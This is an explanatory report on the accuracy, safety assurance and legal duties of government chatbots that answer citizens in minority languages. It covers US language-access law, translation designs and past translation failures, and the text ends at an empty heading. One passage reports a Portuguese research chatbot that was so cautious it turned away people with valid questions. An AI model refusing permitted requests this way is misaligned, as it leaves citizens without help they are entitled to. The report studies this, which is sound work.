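# Safety Assurance for Government Chatbots Serving Minority-Language Citizens

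## Government chatbots and the people who use them in other languages

A government chatbot is a computer program that answers the public's questions about public services in ordinary sentences. Someone types or speaks a question about a benefit, a permit or a deadline, and an AI language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text) composes the reply. Portugal opened one on its gov.pt portal in January 2025, covering more than 2,300 public services (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026, *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*). The British government launched GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 (Horton, 2026, *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*), and the US federal government launched America.gov in September 2026 (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). American states are also building their own. The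 California Governor's Office announced an assistant named AskCA the same month and asked for volunteers to test it (*Government, made easier*, 2026).

Many of the people who most need help with an official letter do not read the country's main language well. A chatbot in their own language could help them much more than an English web page, but it could also give them wrong instructions that nobody at the agency can read.

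### Who needs an answer in another language

The US government uses the term limited English proficient (LEP) for people who speak English less than "very well". The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, in *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), put their number at 27.6 million in 2023, or 8.7% of the population over age five. The Migration Policy Institute's *Frequently Requested Statistics on Immigrants and Immigration in the United States* gives a newer figure of 28.9 million for 2024, about 9% of that age group. Most are immigrants, but about 19% are US-born, including speakers of Native American languages. The national total excludes Puerto Rico, which has another 2.3 million.

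These counts come from a single survey question. The Census Bureau asks how well each member of a household speaks English, with four possible answers from "very well" to "not at all", and counts everyone below "very well" as LEP. The question doesn't cover reading, which is the skill people mainly need to use a text chatbot, but the answers still seem to be a reasonable guide to it. In one Census Bureau study that the Commission reviewed, people who rated their English "very well" scored on average in the same "intermediate" band of a literacy test as people who spoke only English, while those who answered "well" averaged "basic".

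Of the 27.6 million people with limited English proficiency (LEP), 17.6 million speak Spanish. Another 1.8 million speak Chinese, 0.9 million Vietnamese and under 0.6 million Korean, and the numbers drop quickly after that (Navajo has about 38,000). AskCA works in English and Spanish, according to the State of California's *California government AI assistant* page. A national service with the same two languages would leave out some 10 million LEP people, who probably already get worse service than Spanish speakers. The Commission wrote to 121 community organisations, and most of the 20 that replied thought agencies served Spanish speakers well while speakers of less common languages struggled to get interpreters. Twenty replies are limited evidence, but testimony from hospitals and lawyers was consistent with them.

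The number of people who speak an official minority language can be uncertain. The Welsh Government's *Welsh language data from the Annual Population Survey* estimates that 843,700 people in Wales, 27.3% of those aged three or older, could speak Welsh in the year to March 2026. That is about 305,000 more than the 538,300 found by the 2021 census. The survey has temporarily lost its accredited status because of doubts about its quality, so an agency planning a Welsh service cannot be sure how large its audience is. Nearly all adult Welsh speakers also read English, so they can check a doubtful answer against the English page, which recent immigrants and elderly speakers of indigenous languages often cannot do.

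### One name, many languages

Choosing which languages to offer is hard because a single name can cover many languages. In Mexico, for example, *Lenguas indígenas nacionales en riesgo de desaparición*, a catalogue from the national institute of indigenous languages (INALI), lists 364 linguistic variants in 68 groups and 11 families. The country's human rights commission, the CNDH (2022), holds that agencies must treat each variant as a language in education, justice, health and public business. A chatbot with one setting for each of the 68 groups would therefore fall well short of this requirement.

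Mixteco, or Mixtec, is one of those groups. The Endangered Language Alliance estimates that it has up to 500,000 speakers, and notes that neighbouring communities often understand each other while distant ones do not. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights counts more than 50 variants and warns that speakers of one often cannot understand another. Two communities may also differ in how well they understand each other. In field tests from the early 1980s, speakers from Yucunicoco understood about 85% of the Mixtec spoken in Mixtepec, while speakers from Mixtepec understood about 45% of the Mixtec spoken in Yucunicoco.

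This issue also has practical consequences well outside Mexico. A third of California's farm workers come from indigenous Mexican communities, and Ventura County alone has an estimated 20,000 indigenous Mexicans, many of whom speak only an indigenous language. The Commission found that officials often assume these people speak Spanish, and requests for Spanish interpreters can reinforce that mistake. National Geographic's *For speakers of rare languages, COVID care was a struggle to navigate* describes patients with little or no Spanish who ask for a Spanish interpreter because they have learned from experience that no other kind is available. An agency could similarly misread usage records from a Spanish-language chatbot as evidence that its users speak Spanish.

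Whether a text or voice service is more useful depends partly on the language. Many Mixteco speakers who can read do so more easily in Spanish, so a text service in Mixteco might help fewer people than a spoken one. Mandarin and Cantonese speakers share a written language but cannot understand each other's speech, so a text chatbot can serve both groups, while a voice service needs to tell them apart.

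AI systems also handle some languages far better than others, mainly because of how much text exists to train and test them on. A low-resource language is one with little digital text, however many people speak it. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) sorts languages by the number of words in a large cleaned collection of web pages. Its top tier starts at 100 billion words, and its "low-resource" tier runs from 5 million to 2 billion. Below 5 million words, it considers building the language into a model currently infeasible. Icelandic has plenty of text despite having few speakers, whereas Saraiki, spoken by millions in Pakistan, has very little. An agency that ranks languages by local population will therefore get a different list than if it ranked them by how well the software is likely to handle them. *Nsanku* (2026), a study of Ghanaian languages, reviews earlier experiments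 and concludes that the quality of AI translation closely follows the amount of text available.

### Three ways to answer

A developer can make a chatbot answer in another language in three main ways.

In the first approach, machine translation software turns the question into English, or whatever the majority language is, the chatbot works in that language, and the software translates the reply back. This lets the model use its strongest language, and it may be the only workable approach for languages with almost no digital text. Zamir and colleagues built a translation system for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, and found that going through English raised a model's accuracy by about 14% compared with asking the questions directly in Inuktitut. They also point out that any error in translating the question carries through to the final answer.

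The amount of accuracy recovered by translating into English varies a good deal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested how well two AI models checked claims when given the correct evidence. One of them, Llama, was right on 80% of the claims in English but only 18% in Romanian. Machine translation from Romanian into English raised Llama's score to 51% and raised the other model, Qwen, from 34% to 43%. In Greek, too, the gain was large for Llama and small for Qwen. Checking claims is a different task from explaining a benefit, so the percentages do not transfer to a government service, but the result suggests that translation into English should not be relied on to restore accuracy fully.

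In the second design, the model reads the question and writes the answer in the user's language, with no translation step. This is simple and often works well for languages with a lot of text. For others, the model may not reliably produce the requested language, or even its script. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) tested models on translating English sentences directly into low-resource languages, and some scores were close to 1 on a 100-point scale for this reason. More training can help. Zamir and colleagues adapted models to Chichewa and Māori and gained about 12% on average over strong multilingual models. Few agencies will have the means to do this for every language they serve.

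In the third design, the chatbot selects from a set of approved, pre-translated answers instead of generating new text. The translations are done by people with demonstrated skill in both languages and in the vocabulary of the subject, so someone has read the exact words that the citizen will see. However, stored answers don't cover situations that their writers did not foresee, and they go out of date in every language at once when the rules change. The software can also select the wrong answer. A developer can mix the designs, for instance by storing answers about deadlines and eligibility and generating the rest.

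### One question, step by step

Suppose a woman in Florida who speaks Haitian Creole receives a letter about her food benefits. She asks a government chatbot in Creole, "I have a letter about renewing my food assistance. What do I send, and by when?" The chatbot is retrieval-grounded, which means it looks up official pages and then writes its answer from them.

The system must first recognise the language. Her message is short and much of Creole's vocabulary comes from French, so the software may mistake it for French. All three designs are vulnerable to this error, since even a perfect answer in French may be of little use to her.

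The chatbot then has to interpret the question. If it first translates the question into English, "renewing" may become "applying again", which is a different procedure. A model working directly in Creole can make the same mistake, but it leaves no English text in which staff might notice it. A chatbot that uses stored answers may match her words to the approved question about new applications.

The chatbot next searches for relevant pages or stored answers. The research chatbot that Branco and colleagues built as a rival to the gov.pt assistant, for example, compares the question with an index of the portal's pages and retrieves up to ten titles. The model uses those titles to judge whether the question concerns public services. If it does, the system passes up to three full documents to the model, which writes the reply. If not, the system tells the user that the question is out of scope.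 The chatbot failed completely on 6% of the valid test questions, each time because it had wrongly judged the question to be out of scope. Questions and pages were both in Portuguese, the majority language. A clumsy translation of a Creole question would give the same check less information, and a search without translation has to match Creole words to English pages. A system of stored answers has a smaller collection to search, so it will more often find nothing suitable.

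The system can then introduce errors when it writes the answer. Suppose the instruction on the English page is to return the form and proof of income by the 15th. If the system works through English, the model may write a correct answer that the translation software then gets wrong, changing "by the 15th" to "from the 15th". If the model writes directly in the user's language, it may switch to French, or choose an everyday word for "income" that leaves out the user's irregular earnings. Either method can also add information that isn't in the source. Bill Rivers, a language-access specialist, told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that AI-based interpreting tends to insert material that the original does not contain. A stored answer avoids these errors, but it may give last year's date.

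Most services also run a guardrail, a separate filter that checks questions or answers and blocks unsafe ones. If the guardrail checks the English draft, it doesn't check the Creole text that the user receives. If it checks the Creole text, it needs to work well in Creole, and it may block a harmless answer or pass a harmful one. Stored answers need little filtering before they are sent, but the chatbot still has to recognise messages that no stored answer is suitable for, such as one from a person in danger.

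Small failure rates add up along this path. Take some invented figures: the system recognises the language 98% of the time, understands the question 95%, finds the right page 92%, writes a correct answer 95%, and passes that correct answer through the filter 95%. If errors at the different steps are independent of each other, the chance that the user gets a sound answer is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

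or about 77%, although no single step fails more than 8% of the time. Independence is a convenient assumption and probably a false one, since a badly worded question is likely to cause trouble at several steps. If all the failures fell on the same difficult questions, the result would be 92%, the rate of the weakest step. If no question ever failed at more than one step, it would be 75%. Nor does the sum separate failures that the user can see, such as a refusal, from wrong answers that look right.

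### Accuracy, harmlessness and assurance

For a service like this, an answer is accurate if it agrees with the rules in force and contains the information the person needs to act, in a language they understand. By this definition, an answer that lists the right documents but omits the deadline is inaccurate.

Harmlessness means that the answer does not expose the person, or anyone else, to injury, loss or abuse. The two properties overlap, because a family given a wrong deadline can lose its benefits, but neither guarantees the other. A chatbot can be accurate about a medicine and still harm someone who has asked how to take an overdose. It can also become safer by answering fewer questions. Branco and colleagues asked both Portuguese chatbots 61 questions that a public service ought to decline, including a request to diagnose depression. The gov.pt assistant declined them all. The research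 chatbot declined all but one, but it was so cautious that it also turned away people with valid questions.

Assurance is evidence and argument, open to checking, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence needed depends largely on that use. Evidence that is good enough for a chatbot to give opening hours in Vietnamese would be far from enough for it to advise someone on whether to report a change of income. Assurance also has to be in place before anyone relies on the system, and it has to convince someone other than the vendor. The legal requirements for a chatbot's answers are a separate matter.

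In the majority language, an agency can do much of the checking by having experienced caseworkers read the chatbot's answers. California says that its staff review AskCA conversations to find gaps and catch errors, which is feasible in English and Spanish. But an agency may have no staff who can review conversations in Haitian Creole or one of the 50 kinds of Mixteco. If the chatbot translates to and from English, staff can read the English record, but the text the citizen received may be wrong even when that record has no errors.

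Translation errors are also harder to notice than they used to be. Early translation software worked piece by piece, and readers could tell from a garbled sentence that something was wrong. Newer systems translate whole sentences and are more accurate, but their errors often appear in fluent sentences, such as one that gives the wrong date. The woman with the letter reads Creole well, but she cannot tell that the date is wrong because she was asking what it was. The caseworker knows the date but cannot catch the error without being able to read Creole.

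## What language-access law requires of an automated answer

Language access is the duty or practice of making public services usable by people who do not know the majority language well. In the United States, Congress, the courts and federal departments built this duty around school lessons, interpreters and paper forms, and very little of it covers text that a machine writes on request. What an agency owes the woman with the Creole letter depends on who runs the chatbot, which federal department funds the programme and whether her question is about health care. The answer has also changed since early 2025, because the federal government has withdrawn much of its guidance.

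### Title VI and national origin

The main federal statute, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, prohibits discrimination on the ground of race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. It does not list language, so a person who claims a right to help in Creole under Title VI has to show that refusing it amounts to discrimination by national origin. Lawyers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether it does.

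In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court considered San Francisco public schools that taught about 1,800 students of Chinese ancestry in English, which the students did not speak, with no extra help. The Court held that this denied them a meaningful education and violated Title VI, even without proof that the district meant to harm them. Lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a practice looks neutral but falls much harder on one group.

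The Court took a narrower view in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Alabama gave its driving test only in English, and Martha Sandoval sued under a Justice Department regulation that barred recipients of federal money from using methods with a discriminatory effect. The Court held, by five votes to four, that private individuals cannot sue to enforce that regulation. It treated Title VI itself as prohibiting only intentional discrimination and assumed, without deciding, that the regulation was valid. After 2001, someone who got worse service because of language, but had no evidence of intentional discrimination, could no longer sue under the regulation but could still complain to the department that funded the service.

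President Clinton signed Executive Order 13166 in August 2000, directing federal agencies to improve access to their own programmes and those that give out funding to write guidance for the recipients. The government's *Commonly Asked Questions Regarding Limited English Proficient (LEP) Data and Mapping Tool* presented the guidance requirement as a way to enforce an existing Title VI duty, not as a new duty.

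The order did not specify how much help was enough. The Justice Department supplied a four-factor test in guidance issued alongside the order and expanded in 2002. An agency was to weigh how many LEP people it was likely to serve, how often they used the programme, how important the service was to their lives, and how its resources compared with the cost of helping. The 2002 guidance also gave recipients a safe harbour, under which translating vital documents for every language group that made up 5% of the people served, or 1,000 people if that was fewer, counted as strong evidence of compliance.

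A chatbot changes the fourth factor, cost, the most. Software can produce a page of Vietnamese for almost nothing, which weakens the argument that adding another language would cost too much. But the cost of having someone check the Vietnamese has fallen much less, and the test did not separate the cost of producing text from the cost of checking it.

### The 2025 order and the Justice Department memo

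On 1 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and revoked Executive Order 13166. The new order also directed the Attorney General to rescind the guidance issued under the older one. The following month, the Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance, including the four-factor test, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

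On 14 July 2025, the Attorney General sent every federal agency fuller guidance in *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Office of the Attorney General, 2025). In this memo, the Department of Justice undertook to "minimize non-essential multilingual services" across the government and to phase out its own unnecessary ones. It encouraged other agencies to consider running programmes only in English where the law allows, and to spend any savings on English teaching. The memo leaves agency heads to decide what their mission needs and does not require them to stop producing multilingual material. The department also suspended lep.gov, its public website on language access (Department of Justice, *Limited English Proficiency*, 2025).

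The same memo encourages agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" as a cheaper way to communicate with people who have limited English, but it does not explain what responsible use would involve. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) notes that existing federal guidance on AI translation calls for human involvement, and that the memo leaves this out.

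The memo does call for accuracy where an agency considers a multilingual service "mission critical", and for a note that the English version is authoritative. That note makes sense on a translated leaflet, since the reader can take both versions to someone who knows English, but it would help much less under a chatbot's answer in Creole. The woman would learn that the binding text is one she cannot read, and if the chatbot wrote its answer directly in Creole, that answer may have no English version.

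The Attorney General promised new guidance for public comment within 180 days, by 10 January 2026, but it appeared about ten months late. *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only* (Political Wire, 2026), relaying a Washington Sun report of 12 November 2026, quotes the instruction that agencies "should strive to operate solely in English". *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language for Federal Agency* (Williams, 2026) gives 11 January as the deadline for comments, so the department could still change the guidance.

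### The end of disparate-impact liability

The regulation that Sandoval could not enforce remained in place for another 24 years, until the Department of Justice repealed it in a final rule that took effect on 10 December 2025. As a result, the department now pursues recipients of its money, such as police forces and courts, only for intentional discrimination. National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026) reports that the Labor Department made the same change from 2 July 2026. On 23 July the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced a similar rule, effective immediately. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes that HHS issued the rule without first asking for public comment. The Justice Department had not asked for comment before issuing its rule either.

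Suppose a state agency's chatbot gives the right deadline 95% of the time in English and 70% in Creole. Under the old rules, a federal department could have asked whether that gap excluded people by national origin in practice, and whether the agency had a good reason for it. Now the department has to show that the agency meant to discriminate. Knowing about the gap and launching anyway would probably not be enough by itself, since the Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that intent means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. Hardly any agency sets out to give Creole speakers wrong dates, so a rule against intentional discrimination will rarely apply to a chatbot's mistakes.

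Test results could still be evidence. HHS says it will consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates possible intentional discrimination, and the Justice Department says much the same. An agency that fixed errors in every language except the one spoken by an unpopular group would need a good explanation for the difference.

The old rules gave limited protection in practice. The Justice Department said it had enforced them only in a "minimal and sporadic" way since *Sandoval*. It counted just over 100 active investigations and compliance reviews under Title VI for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, while it made about 21,600 awards over a four-year period.

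### The argument over the 2025 policy

Supporters of the policy argue that a shared language unites a diverse country and helps newcomers take part in public life. According to the Attorney General, many officials had read the Clinton order as requiring far more translation than the law did, which cost money and gave people less reason to learn English. A Department of Justice press release describes the old approach as "straining federal resources and impeding the assimilation of new Americans". Supporters also argue that operating in one language would keep forms, notices and websites consistent. They see AI translation as a cheap way to help those who still need it while the savings go to English classes.

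The legal argument for the policy starts from the difference between language and national origin. People can learn a language, and those who share a national origin may speak several. The Attorney General's memo cites several court decisions that declined to equate the two. One of them, *Soberal-Perez v. Heckler* (1983), allowed the federal government to give applicants for Social Security disability benefits forms and instructions only in English. The Attorney General accepts that officials can use language as a cover for national-origin discrimination, but maintains that such cases are rare, and acknowledges contrary decisions in a footnote. In one of them, a Florida court recognised a "common-sense interrelationship" between limited English and national origin.

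The National Immigration Law Center argues in *Trump Administration's Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025) that the President cannot change a statute by executive order. The attorneys general of 14 states argue in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate-impact liability is a longstanding and constitutional tool, needed to find hidden or unintended barriers. The Justice Department responded to a version of that argument that fear of liability pushes recipients to balance their results by race, which the Constitution forbids. That worry seems to fit hiring or university admissions better than translation, because an agency can correct a wrong date in Creole without treating anyone differently by race.

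The two sides also disagree about whether *Lau* is still good law. The Attorney General calls it "since overruled". The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025) responds that *Sandoval* did not address language access or alter the rights in Title VI. Both seem to overstate their case. *Sandoval* arose from Alabama's English-only test, and the Court plainly rejected *Lau*'s view that the statute itself reaches unintended effects. But it did not formally overrule *Lau* or decide whether the test was lawful. The government has the stronger argument about intent, but it is much less clear that a recipient is safe from a Title VI claim if it knowingly leaves people without any usable service.

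The dispute over AI translation is more practical. Sonny Hashmi, a former General Services Administration official who now works for a software company, told Nextgov that automated translation generally gets worse with specialised material such as legal and policy documents. Hashmi asked what happens to someone who misses a benefit because they misunderstood a form, and suggested that agencies have people validate translations and give users a clear way to ask questions. The memo forbids neither, so an agency could follow both its advice on AI and Hashmi's on checking.

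### What binds federal agencies and what binds everyone else

Title VI applies to recipients of federal money, not to services that a federal agency runs itself. Executive Order 13166 covered those services until March 2025. The operators of America.gov therefore seem to have no general duty to answer in any language but English. They must still obey statutes that cover particular programmes, and disability law requires federal agencies to communicate effectively with disabled people, including those who are deaf.

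The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* correctly says that the 2025 order and memo apply only to federal agencies and leave unchanged the obligations of funding recipients, such as states, counties, hospitals and charities. However, the later repeal of the disparate-impact rules did change what federal departments will enforce against recipients. Recipients also have less official advice to follow, because the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its guidance to them from 14 July 2026 (AILA, *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance*, 2026). That guidance told organisations how to identify the languages people needed and what help to offer. Quintero Bonilla (2026), in *Crece la incertidumbre para millones de inmigrantes*, explains to Spanish-speaking readers that the duties in Title VI still apply without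 it.

Some programmes have their own language rules. The federal food-assistance statute, for instance, requires states to use bilingual staff and printed material in areas where many low-income households speak another language. That should help the woman in Florida get a notice or speak to someone in Creole, though Congress did not write the statute with chatbots in mind. The most detailed rule, and the one that deals directly with machine translation, covers health care.

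### The human-review rule in health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money or that HHS runs itself, so here a federal agency has the same duties as a state. The language rules are in a 2024 HHS regulation, 45 CFR 92.201. The July 2026 repeal left them in place because, as LeadingAge notes, HHS changed only its Title VI regulations. A federal court has voided other parts of the 2024 rule, which IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) describes as concerning gender identity. Opponents could still challenge the language rules. Because Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, they could argue that it too covers only intentional discrimination.

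The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, begins with a general duty to take reasonable steps to give each person with limited English meaningful access. Any language help that this requires must be free, accurate and timely, and must protect the person's privacy and ability to make their own decisions. Paragraph (c)(3) then deals with machine translation. A qualified human translator must review it in any one of these situations:

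- the underlying text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source material contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Any one of these conditions is enough, and most substantive questions to a health agency would meet at least one. For example, "Send proof of income by the 15th" is plain language, but a person's coverage may depend on it.

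A qualified translator has demonstrated skill in writing and understanding both languages and can handle the specialised vocabulary without adding, leaving out or changing anything. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to the organisations the rule covers, warns them not to rely on an employee's own claim to meet this standard. A caseworker who grew up speaking Creole at home, for example, does not automatically qualify.

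Paragraph (c)(3) does not specify when the review must happen. The letter allows it to come afterwards in an emergency, such as when an ambulance worker has no other way to talk to a patient, but a translator must still check the translation as soon as practicable. This exception would make little sense unless review normally came first. A chatbot that translates critical answers as it goes sends them within seconds, before a translator can review them. On this reading, it breaks the rule each time unless the user is in an emergency, which most are not.

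The rule may also apply to what the user types. If software translates a Creole question into English before the chatbot answers, that machine translation may include text critical to the person's benefits, such as a description of their income. An agency that reviews only its outgoing messages would miss this translation.

The rule probably does not apply to the woman's question, because food assistance is not a health programme. It would apply if her letter were about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In Florida the same department decides eligibility for both, so a single chatbot could need a translator's review for one renewal question and not for the next, even though a family could lose its benefits because of a wrong date in either case.

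### Is an answer written directly in Spanish a translation?

The Office for Civil Rights letter restates the regulation's definition of machine translation as automated translation that "is text based and provides instant translations between various languages". A chatbot that drafts in English and then translates the draft into Spanish clearly fits this definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model that writes its answer directly in Spanish.

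On a narrow reading, paragraph (c)(3) does not cover a model that composes its answers in Spanish. To translate is to turn an existing text into another language, and the paragraph refers to an "underlying text" and to "source documents or materials". A model that composes in Spanish has no English answer to convert. It is more like a bilingual employee answering an inquiry than a translator working through a document. The letter also says that these problems mostly arise when organisations translate documents, which suggests that it was written with something like Google Translate in mind. An agency could fairly add that HHS could have explicitly regulated everything a machine writes in Spanish if it had wanted to.

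The broad reading relies on the fact that most government chatbots are retrieval-grounded, meaning they take their answers from official pages. In the United States, most of those pages are in English. The English page is then the source document, and the chatbot automatically and instantly gives the reader its content in Spanish. It may shorten or rearrange the page, but human translators also do that when they summarise. This reading also fits the rule's purpose, which is to stop people from relying on unchecked text about their rights. Otherwise a developer could avoid the review requirement by removing the English draft, which would leave staff with even less to check.

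For a chatbot that works from English pages, the broad reading seems better, although a court that kept closely to the word "translation" might disagree. HHS did not settle the question in paragraph (c)(3) or in the letter, which states that it is not binding on the public. The narrow reading is strongest for a model that answers from its training alone, or from pages that a person wrote in Spanish. The result is odd in the first case, because a chatbot that consults no official source would have the best claim to exemption from human review.

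An agency that won that argument would still have to comply with the rest of the regulation. If it relies on the Spanish chatbot to give people meaningful access, the chatbot's answers still have to be accurate. Without a translator's review, the agency would need other evidence that they are.

The definition covers text-based translation. For speech, the regulation requires organisations to offer a qualified interpreter whenever interpretation is needed. A voice assistant in Mixteco might be a useful addition, but the organisation would still have to offer a human interpreter.

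### What compliance could look like

The surest approach is to have a qualified translator approve the answers before anyone sees them, as in the stored-answer design. The translator can review a sentence such as "Return the form by" once, and the software can fill in each person's date. This satisfies paragraph (c)(3) for the outgoing text, but the translator has not checked that the software will choose the right answer to each question.

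An agency could instead let the chatbot generate replies to low-stakes questions and send all others to an approved answer, an interpreter or a bilingual member of staff. The Office for Civil Rights letter supports this division. Where the rule does not require review, the Office asks organisations to warn people that the translation may contain errors. The risk is that the software will sort questions wrongly. For example, it may misinterpret a Creole question about losing coverage and class it as a general enquiry, and the warning will not show the reader which part of the answer is wrong.

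Holding each critical answer until a translator has read it would satisfy the wording of the rule but could be very expensive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot writes 2,000 such answers a day and a translator needs three minutes for each. The work would take 100 hours a day, or about 13 full-time translators across all the languages. The answers must also arrive soon enough to meet the duty to give timely help. Under the 2002 Justice Department guidance, as quoted in an archived federal *Language Access Plan*, help was timely if it came soon enough to avoid effectively denying the service or delaying important rights. The department has withdrawn that guidance, but the test is still sensible. By that test, a reply the next morning would be too late for a form due tonight, though fine for one due in two weeks.

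Reviewing a sample of conversations afterwards is much cheaper and could help an agency show that its service is generally accurate. But it would not satisfy paragraph (c)(3), which requires review of "the translation", not just a sample of translations. Asking users to click a box accepting unreviewed answers would not satisfy it either. The regulation lets people decline language help, but that does not allow an agency to offer only help that falls short of the rule.

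### State law and the bill in Congress

State laws can require more than the federal minimum. New Jersey's language-access law, signed in January 2024, requires executive-branch agencies that deal directly with the public to provide interpreters and to translate their vital documents into at least the seven languages most common among residents with limited English. Under California's Dymally-Alatorre Bilingual Services Act of 1973, a state agency's duties to provide bilingual staff and translated material depend on whether a language group makes up at least 5% of the people a local office serves.

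Neither approach fits a chatbot well. Its answer is not obviously a "vital document", though it may tell someone whether to file one, and the software is not an interpreter in the ordinary sense. An agency in New Jersey could translate every required form correctly and still run a chatbot that describes them wrongly. Both laws also favour common languages. Mixteco is unlikely to be among the top seven languages in any state, but its speakers might pass the 5% threshold at a local office in Ventura County if staff do not record them as Spanish speakers.

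State civil rights law may matter more now that federal departments have dropped disparate impact. Fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, maintain that their states' laws and federal law still prohibit practices that unfairly exclude a group when a less harmful option is available. Using a chatbot that scores much lower in one language than in English on matched questions could be such a practice. A complainant would still have to connect language to national origin or another ground that the state's law protects.

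The Language Access for All Act of 2026 would restore language-access duties for federal agencies. Four members of Congress introduced it in January (Hanson, 2026, *Language Access Bill Targets Trump's English-Only Order*). Under the text published by the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus (CAPAC, 2026), agencies would have to write language-access plans that identify which groups are likely to need their services. The plans would have to follow the Justice Department's 2000 guidance and new technical standards, which could include rules on AI translation. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

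### Duties to official languages in Canada and Wales

The American rules protect people because their English is limited. Official-language laws give speakers a right to use their language whether or not they also know the majority language, so a Welsh speaker who is fluent in English may have a stronger legal claim to a good chatbot than a Creole speaker who knows no English.

Canada's Official Languages Act gives the public the right to deal with the head offices of federal institutions in English or French, and with other offices where there is significant demand. The Act requires more than reasonable steps to serve people in both languages. In *DesRochers v. Canada (Industry)* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the two language communities are entitled to services of equal quality, which may require different content for each. A federal chatbot that was noticeably worse in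 French would therefore be hard to defend, even if the difference was unintentional and its French was useful. A user could complain to the Commissioner of Official Languages and then ask the Federal Court for a remedy.

The Canadian government also has a large bilingual workforce and its own Translation Bureau to check the answers. The Act does not extend the same right to speakers of Inuktitut or immigrant languages. Territorial laws protect Inuktitut in Nunavut, but finding enough people there to review a chatbot's answers would be much harder.

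The Welsh Language (Wales) Measure 2011 gave Welsh official status and created a commissioner who can require public bodies to meet detailed standards. The commissioner sends each body a compliance notice listing the standards it must follow and when they take effect. Typical standards require a council to answer Welsh letters in Welsh, keep its Welsh web pages fully functional, and treat Welsh no less favourably than English. Separate standards cover letters, websites and apps, and a chatbot resembles all three. A council that offered a chatbot only in English, or a much weaker one in Welsh, would struggle to comply with any of them. The commissioner can impose a penalty of up to £5,000.

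These standards mostly bind bodies in Wales. UK government departments generally follow older Welsh-language schemes under the Welsh Language Act 1993, which aims at equal treatment of Welsh and English so far as is appropriate and reasonably practicable. A person in Cardiff could therefore have a stronger right to a Welsh answer from the city council's chatbot than from GOV.UK Chat.

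## Documented failures in benefits, immigration and health services

Most of the well-documented language failures in public services involve web pages, leaflets and application forms. There is much less public evidence about chatbots, because anyone can keep a leaflet and show it to someone else, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. The older cases are still useful to an agency planning a chatbot, because they show how officials came to publish text they could not read, and a chatbot's answers can go wrong in the same ways.

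### Virginia's vaccine page

In early 2021, the Virginia Department of Health's English web page of frequently asked questions about COVID-19 vaccines said "the vaccine is not required", meaning that the state would not force anyone to have it. The Spanish version said "la vacuna no es necesaria", or "the vaccine is not necessary". The department relied on Google Translate for its website, according to WAVY's *Translation on Virginia Department of Health's website told Spanish readers*.

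The department's communications director at first defended the sentence, telling reporters that many Spanish speakers would understand it as intended. This is partly fair, since Spanish speakers do use "no es necesario" to mean that someone doesn't have to do something. But a person deciding whether to get vaccinated could easily take the sentence as medical advice, and "no es obligatoria" ("is not compulsory") would have avoided the problem. A reviewer who checked only whether the Spanish was a possible translation of the English might well have approved the department's wording.

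Students at George Mason University, not department staff, spotted the error, according to the American Translators Association. They told their teacher, Rebecca Vargas-Jackson, who belonged to the state's vaccination advisory group, and the group raised the matter at a meeting. According to Graham's *Carroll Foy announces proposals for stronger communication with Latinx community*, the sentence stayed online for nearly a month. It might have stayed longer if Vargas-Jackson had not had direct contact with state officials.

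A newspaper investigation then found that the department had translated critical vaccine information mainly through Google Translate and three marketing agencies that did not list translation among their services, according to MultiLingual's *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap*. Google cautions medical providers against using the free tool for medical translation.

The department corrected the sentence but kept using the same method for a while. Graham reports in *VDH caught using Google Translate for Spanish version of COVID-19 page again* that a journalist whose first language is Spanish found Google Translate on the state's new vaccine registration site the following month. The Commonwealth Institute (2021), which analyses state policy, was still criticising Virginia's agencies in July 2021 for relying on automated translation and unpaid bilingual residents. The Virginia Department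 of Health's *Language Access Resource Guide* (2025) describes a better arrangement, with a translation manager, a library of translated documents and a comparison of outside vendors' prices.

How much harm the sentence did is unclear. Latinos in Virginia were catching the virus at alarming rates, so even a small effect on vaccination could have mattered. But people had many reasons for delaying a vaccine in early 2021, and the reports include no case of someone delaying because of this page.

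Public Health Post's *Vaccinations Lost in Translation* describes a civil rights complaint that the National Health Law Program filed in April 2021. People who selected Spanish on the Massachusetts COVID-19 website were sent to an English page for booking appointments. The complaint also covered translations from the City and County of Los Angeles that were "up to 50% inaccurate". That figure describes the worst material, so it gives little idea of how accurate a typical page was.

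### Disaster aid in Yup'ik and Iñupiaq

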